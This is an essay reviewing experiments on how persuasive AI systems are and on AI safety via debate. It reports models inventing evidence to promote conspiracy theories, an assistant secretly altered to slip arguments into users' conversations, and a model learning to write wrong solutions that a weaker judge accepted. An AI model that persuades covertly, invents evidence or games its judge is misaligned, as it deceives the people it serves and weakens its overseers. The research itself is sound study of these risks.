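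In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. The disguise was imperfect, since only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert later described a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

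In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected debates about COVID-19 conspiracy theories to reduce belief more when the partner was labelled as an AI, but they reduced it less. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points when participants thought they were debating a human and by 7.9 when they knew they were debating an AI. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people had started with similar beliefs, but they may have been harder to fool in general, so removing them from only one group could have made the human label look more effective than it was.

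In another set of experiments, the AI label made people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more as a result. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

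These findings conflict, perhaps partly because the topics differ. Someone who doesn't care much when people exercise can easily drop the subject with a machine, while someone who distrusts vaccines may be on guard against one. But Ballot and colleagues also measured counter-arguing and found no clear difference between the labels. Tomaino's result is a plausible account of some conversations, but it hasn't been established for all of them.

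When listeners believe a model won't change its position, they may raise fewer of the objections that, in Mercier's account, make lazy speakers improve their arguments. They may also never find out how strong the model's good arguments are. The belief is often wrong, since many models give up their position too easily.

Labels matter less for written political messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. Labeling them as human-written rather than AI-written added 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. People's opinion of the particular system matters somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, report that an AI persuades less when people think it is biased. Costello and colleagues pooled three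 of their experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. Some dependence on trust is reasonable when a listener can't check every claim.

### More claims, more persuasion

Conspiracy theories are an unusual case because most of the good evidence is on one side. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary political disagreements on a much larger scale. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position.

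The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the best result. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning method that relies on sympathetic listening.

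They then counted 466,769 claims that a fact-checker could test. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Across all the conditions they tested, including different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Personal tailoring had a much smaller effect. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. They also trained models on such information. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

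This is consistent with the conspiracy dialogues, in which the AI answered each believer's own evidence. In the political experiments, every model could read and respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation, and the comparison shows that a file on the listener adds little to that. Answering the listener's objections may still help, since conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, a larger advantage than in the conspiracy experiments.

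Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among them. For the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

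The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the AI persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it didn't become more persuasive. That is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, Mitchell and Douglas count only genuine facts as reasons, so by their standard the settings that persuaded best were also the ones in which the AI most often failed to give reasons.

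### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the political part of the study, participants discussed ten British policy proposals by text without being told whether their partner was human. The best persuaders in most of the human groups could win up to £1,000.

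| Persuader | Shift compared with an unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. None of the 275 people in the main comparisons did better than the AI's average.

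Forty-three of the debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same round of the experiment was 6.0 points before the training and 4.1 after it.

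The most informative change was to hold the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.6 either way. Factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

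So the AI argued no better, sentence for sentence, than a good debater. It may have argued slightly worse, because even under the limit it wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with 280 for the coached debaters. It wrote more because its conversations had more turns. The limit also changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A further study tested whether the AI could get people to act. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on every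 quality they were asked about, including emotional ones. The study therefore shows that the AI's advantage extends to persuading people to give small sums, but not that the information it provided caused that advantage.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

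### Better supplied with reasons, or just longer?

A favourable reading of these results is that people respond to reasons and AI systems supply more of them. Listeners have different doubts, so a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely than one who makes 12 to include the claim that matters to a given person. That would satisfy Mitchell and Douglas's third condition, which requires the listener to recognise only some of the reasons. Two findings fit this reading. In the conspiracy experiments, the effect collapsed when the AI gave no facts or arguments. In the debating study, persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

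The other reading is that people receive more claims than they can check and take the quantity as a sign that the case is strong. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, 37 claims come to one every 23 seconds, including the time the participant spends writing. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments is one of the cues people use when they aren't weighing the merits. The number of claims is also a poor guide to the evidence when one advocate has selected them all or when several come from the same source.

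Participants in the debating study clearly did not check much of what they were told. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate ones.

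That finding counts less against the flattering reading than it seems to. Someone who hears that a policy cut hospital waiting times by a fifth, and can't check it, may reasonably favour the policy more. If the figure is false, the persuader has misled them, but they were still responding to the claim's content. To show that quantity works as a cue, an experiment would have to show that people are persuaded by claims that wouldn't support the conclusion even if they were true.

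The short replies in *Just the Facts* are some evidence that persuasion doesn't simply increase with the number of claims. They cut the number of claims per conversation from about 26 to 18. If each claim added 0.3 points of persuasion, as in the 2025 political study, belief should have fallen by about 2.5 points less than with full-length replies. It fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, with plausible values ranging from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. But 18 claims may already be too many to check, and each extra claim may have less effect than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues state that their own data can't separate the possible explanations.

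### An experiment that would separate them

Experiments have to vary the number of claims and their quality independently. Costello and colleagues similarly recommend that studies of conspiracy beliefs separately vary the amount, selection and specificity of the evidence.

Suppose researchers wrote messages containing either 5 or 30 claims, all of them true. In some messages every claim would be strong, meaning relevant to the conclusion. In others every claim would be weak, meaning nearly irrelevant, such as the claim that cars have four wheels when the conclusion is that tourists visit London. The researchers would add neutral background material to make all the messages the same length. A separate group would judge each claim on its own, with no time limit, to confirm which claims were strong. The table gives invented results for the two extremes.

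| Shift in opinion (invented points) | 5 strong | 30 strong | 5 weak | 30 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond only to reasons | 7 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| People respond only to quantity | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Both extremes predict that 30 strong claims will persuade people better than 5, which is roughly the comparison existing studies have made. Their predictions differ most for weak claims. If 30 irrelevant facts persuade people much better than 5 do, people are using quantity as a cue. Real results would probably fall between the extremes, and might differ between people who care about the issue and people who don't.

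Two additions would make the test more informative. The researchers could give some participants 5 strong claims chosen to answer the doubts they had expressed. If those worked as well as 30 general ones, volume would help mainly by making a persuader more likely to include the right reason. The researchers could also tell some participants who received 30 claims afterwards that the most important one was mistaken. People who had relied on that claim should move back towards their old opinion, while people impressed by the number of claims would still have 29 left and should hardly move.

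### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured what happens when people use an AI system for their own purposes and the system slips in an argument.

The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states and gave them a specially built assistant. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly changed the assistant for some of the voters. For the next eight weeks, it argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other voters kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

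Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 1 percentage point for the stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Other political subjects would offer even fewer openings. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in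 the last week of September 2026.

But rarity can't fully explain the weak effect. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those who received it more often didn't change their views more. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Such short mentions contain few reasons and few claims of any kind, so their weak effect is consistent with both readings of the earlier results.

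The secrecy didn't entirely work either. People with the altered assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A determined company might shift opinions more than this study did, because the researchers deliberately restrained the assistant, relied on instructions instead of special training, and studied only one policy. But they also chose a policy on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

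These results limit what we can conclude from the laboratory studies about AI systems shifting public opinion unnoticed. They are less reassuring about a person who asks for advice. The woman with two cars raised the question herself and read a reply that was only about that question, so her case is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints.

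## Checking whether true claims have an advantage

If people change their minds because of reasons, true claims should be easier to argue for than false ones. More good evidence supports them, and a listener who keeps probing a false claim should eventually find something that doesn't fit. Over many conversations, the same persuader should move people further towards true claims than towards false ones. This difference is the persuader's truth advantage.

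But invented evidence can work just as well. A woman who can't look up the new van's mileage will respond to a made-up figure as she would to the real one. False claims might even be easier to argue for, because a persuader who makes things up can choose whatever figure helps most. Researchers can test whether true claims have an advantage by having one model argue for both sides.

### The same theories argued both ways

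*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave ratings between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

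The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two changes could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and gave similar results, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Its safeguards hardly mattered, because it still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

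Participants in the first experiment also rated the model more highly when it argued misleadingly for a theory than when it argued against one. They gave its arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84. They also found it more collaborative and reported hearing more that was new to them, but considered it about equally unbiased in both cases. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the listener. The second experiment gave similar ratings, but a pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the model that argued against theories, which is hard to reconcile with the results of these two.

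A correction reversed the false beliefs. After the first conversation, the researchers told everyone in the misled group that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

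In the fourth experiment, a model argued some people out of a theory. They also had a corrective conversation afterwards, but kept their new view. Truth therefore had an advantage once somebody checked the arguments. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript, and few people who are misled in ordinary life get a correction like that.

### The truth instruction

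The third experiment repeated the second but changed GPT-4o's instructions. The researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence, told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", and asked it to aim to be both accurate and persuasive.

To check whether the model followed the instruction, the researchers had one model split the conversations into separate claims and pick out those concrete enough to check, about 12 per conversation. Another model, with access to the live web, scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false. When the tested model argued for a theory, 22.8% of claims were false without the instruction and 5.9% with it.

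The misleading effect fell too, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the second was about ten years younger on average. But if the second group had simply been harder to persuade, both effects should have shrunk.

In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to such cases. But their figures imply that belief still rose by nearly 8 points when the model did argue for the theory. On that calculation, these cases explain a little under half of the drop in the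 effect, and the rest came from the arguments being less persuasive.

An effect of nearly 8 points from mostly accurate claims is still large. The model could no longer invent evidence, but it could choose which facts to mention. For example, it could say that American agencies once ran secret experiments on the public and that aircraft trails can last for hours, but leave out that the trails are mostly ice. These true statements would together give a false impression. As with the manufacturer's favourable drug trial, a persuader could have found such facts whether or not the theory was true.

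Belief rose even in the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training a model to satisfy customers nearly doubled the harm from misleading them with true statements.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. All four models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were told to, and belief in it rose by 16 to 23 points.

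GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and explicitly refused in 16%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. A developer can evidently build in something like the truth instruction, although the other three developers had not.

False claims don't seem to explain why the other models persuaded people. When promoting theories, Claude made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 82% and Gemini 89%, yet Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones.

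Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, and Gemini had no clear effect. People may be more cautious about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. But nobody posted anything, so these are only stated intentions.

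### Paid persuaders in a quiz

A quiz allows the same test on claims more ordinary than conspiracy theories. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

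People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Paid human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%, so Claude was better than they were at both helping and misleading. In a follow-up with different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% and lowered it to 57.8%.

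Claude's advantage over people shrank as the quiz went on. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with right answers didn't clearly change. People followed Claude's advice less often after they had once stayed confident in a right answer it argued against, which suggests that some of them had noticed it was unreliable.

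### Calculating a truth advantage

The calculation is a subtraction:

truth advantage = average shift towards true claims − average shift towards false claims

The table applies it to both studies. The conspiracy figures are points of belief, and the quiz figures are percentage points of correct answers compared with people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Towards truth | Towards falsehood | Truth advantage |
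|---|---|---|---|
| *Conspiracy theories* | | | |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o with truth instruction | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |
| *Quiz* | | | |
| Human persuaders | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 |
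| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Most people would have chosen the right answer without any help, so this 43-point gap isn't all due to an advantage in arguing for true claims. Measuring that advantage requires a comparison with people who took the quiz alone.

Even the corrected figures depend on how many answers were right to begin with. Because 70.2% were, Claude could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points but could lower it by up to 70.2. It achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. By that measure, true claims had the advantage, though people may also hold their wrong answers less firmly than their right ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using questions that about half of people get right, which would remove most of the problem.

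An average across models can also hide a truth advantage. The separate figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini range from −6.1 to +9.2 points, but their average is 0.2, which on its own suggests that truth makes no difference. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so the differences between the models are uncertain.

Average effects can also be similar when people respond in different ways. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because people who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points. People who start below 40 can't fall by that much either, but the average starting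 score was 55, so the limit on rising probably affected more people.

### What the listener already knows

The advantage may also depend on whether listeners know enough to notice a bad argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. A persuader then argued against some of their answers, whether right or wrong.

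When people were unsure of their answer, truth made no clear difference. GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of them when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. In a later experiment, people were about 90% confident in their answers. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of them when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 65% and 33% for human persuaders. The advantage of arguing for the right answer was clear for all persuaders together and for the humans alone, but for GPT-5 alone it narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment could not establish that the advantage was larger for humans than for GPT-5.

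Another of the experiments suggests that the reasoning itself matters. Some people had a conversation, and others read only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among those who never learned which answers were right, conversation persuaded them of right answers 81% of the time and of wrong ones 48%. Hints persuaded them of right answers 25% of the time and of wrong ones 32%, so right answers had no advantage when nobody argued for them. However, each adviser in this comparison was either always right or always wrong, so people may partly have been responding to what it had told them earlier.

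True claims could also appear to have an advantage because persuaders argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when their assigned position fitted their prior beliefs, and a capable model's beliefs about such questions are mostly true. This doesn't seem to explain the results for human persuaders, who succeeded 50% of the time when arguing for their own initial answer and 48% when arguing against it.

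### The 2025 election dialogues

Many political arguments concern choices that are neither true nor false. Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers told the models to be respectful and stick to facts. In the United States, the model argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris to 2,306 participants (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

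Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about the candidates' personalities.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more claims that were inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information supporting one side than the other. The gap doesn't mean that inaccuracy made the models more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

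These results can't be used to measure a truth advantage, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should prefer Carney or Poilievre. A tester can still report how accurate each side's claims were and how far each side moved people. If the less accurate side persuades equally well, its success isn't evidence that its claims are sound.

### Judging a persuader by its success

By Bayes' rule, having been persuaded of a claim is only weak evidence that it is true. Suppose GPT-5 argues for right and wrong answers equally often, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment, and changes a confident person's mind. The likelihood ratio is 78 ÷ 63, or about 1.2, so the probability that the new answer is right rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. For a human persuader, the ratio is about 2 and the probability rises to 0.66. For people who were unsure of their answers, the ratio was slightly below 1,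 so being persuaded of an answer was no evidence that it was right.

In ordinary use, an AI system usually argues for the claims its training and instructions favour. If those claims are mostly true, the people it persuades will mostly be right, but only because of which side it took. The same system with different instructions could mislead them about as easily.

Ranking systems by success would also favour the wrong ones. Averaged over arguments for and against false theories, GPT-4o moved people by 12.9 points without safeguards and by 7.8 points with the truth instruction. With the instruction, it was still nearly as good at arguing against false theories, so almost all of the drop came from being less able to mislead people.

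A record of good advice is a better guide than persuasiveness, but people can use it only if they find out whether the advice was good. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser gave either four right answers or four wrong ones. It then argued against a right answer that the participant was about 95% sure of. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each question, the adviser with the bad record persuaded 21%. Among those who hadn't, it persuaded 48%, and the adviser with the good record persuaded no more of them.

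Feedback also made the adviser with the good record more dangerous. It persuaded 67% of the people who knew its first four answers had been right. Like the man with the planned lie in Gorin's example, it earned their trust with true claims and then used that trust to mislead them.

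## Setting AI systems to argue against each other

A system that argues for one side can mislead people about as easily as it informs them, partly because nobody else in the conversation has a reason to expose what it invents or leaves out. A second system arguing for the other side would have that reason. If the van dealer's system quoted a false mileage, a rival dealer's system could look up the real figure and tell the woman. But hearing from both systems might just double the number of claims she has to check.

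### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a zero-sum game. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge, who could know much less than the models, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the models by having them play each other many times.

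The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The game ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Bob had invented the express service, Alice would only have to show that it doesn't exist. The judge might not have thought of passports, but can follow each point once somebody raises it.

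A debate can also reduce a question that is too big for the judge to one the judge can answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask her how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points out a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

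Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to show how much debate could help a judge. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who sees only one answer and its supporting evidence is limited to problems in NP, which most computer scientists think is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real models don't play perfectly.

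In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two players arguing for different digits chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% without a debate. The players couldn't falsify the pixels they revealed.

### Judges who could not see the text

Later experiments gave the judge something similar to rely on. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held debates on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. In each three-round debate, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

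Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several possible arguments at each turn, model judges became more accurate in debates, where both sides became more persuasive, but less accurate with a single adviser.

These debates may have worked mainly by finding the relevant passages. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. It also beat the judge answering alone when only the debaters could see a text, but it gave little or no advantage on the other tasks. Judges who could read the hidden text did better than those who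 watched a debate about it.

### People judging unfamiliar and contested claims

The next experiments used claims about the real world, on which people may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They could question the AI debaters, which had reference sources.

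In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Each person judged only one exchange.

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer, first without help and then with it. Khan and colleagues measured the two rates in separate conditions, while the other two studies measured the same people before and after the help.

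| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Judges scored higher with debate than with a single adviser each time, but the comparison favors debate. The researchers told the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. If an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90%, and adding an opponent could lower that score. Kenton and colleagues call the single adviser a weak baseline. The results are most relevant to someone who doesn't know whose side an adviser is on, like the woman using the dealer's system.

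Much of the benefit of debate in the COVID-19 study came from leading fewer people away from right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Among sceptics, debate finished 4.7 points ahead of the single adviser, but this difference could be due to chance. Even the single adviser was more persuasive when it was right, winning over judges who disagreed with it in 75% of sessions, compared with 51% when it was wrong.

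Carro and colleagues reported a larger gain than Rahman and colleagues (16 points versus 7), but the debate group in Carro's study started well below chance and ended not far above it. The single-adviser group started 10 points higher, so it had less room to improve. Someone who relied on these judges would still get the wrong answer about two times in five.

### Rhetoric with an opponent present

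An opponent can refute a false claim more easily than it can undo the effect of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use jargon, include fallacies or keep returning to an early piece of information, and left the other side's unchanged. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong.

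The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The opponent's speeches were also fixed, so it couldn't respond to the rewriting. A live opponent might have told the judge that the jargon meant nothing. Such a warning could help, because the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%).

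Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the truthful side always went first in the same two, which may have been easier.

### When the judge is a weaker model

People can't judge the millions of exchanges that training a model takes, so developers would like to use models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

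*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a setup in which one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Neither the solver nor the critic has to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject, so the comparison with a single adviser is fairer than in the earlier studies. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions.

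In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. An objection such as "this program fails when the list is empty" is useful to a judge who tries an empty list. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

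All these experiments used models without further training, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model earned rewards for solutions that a weaker model judged to be correct. Without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

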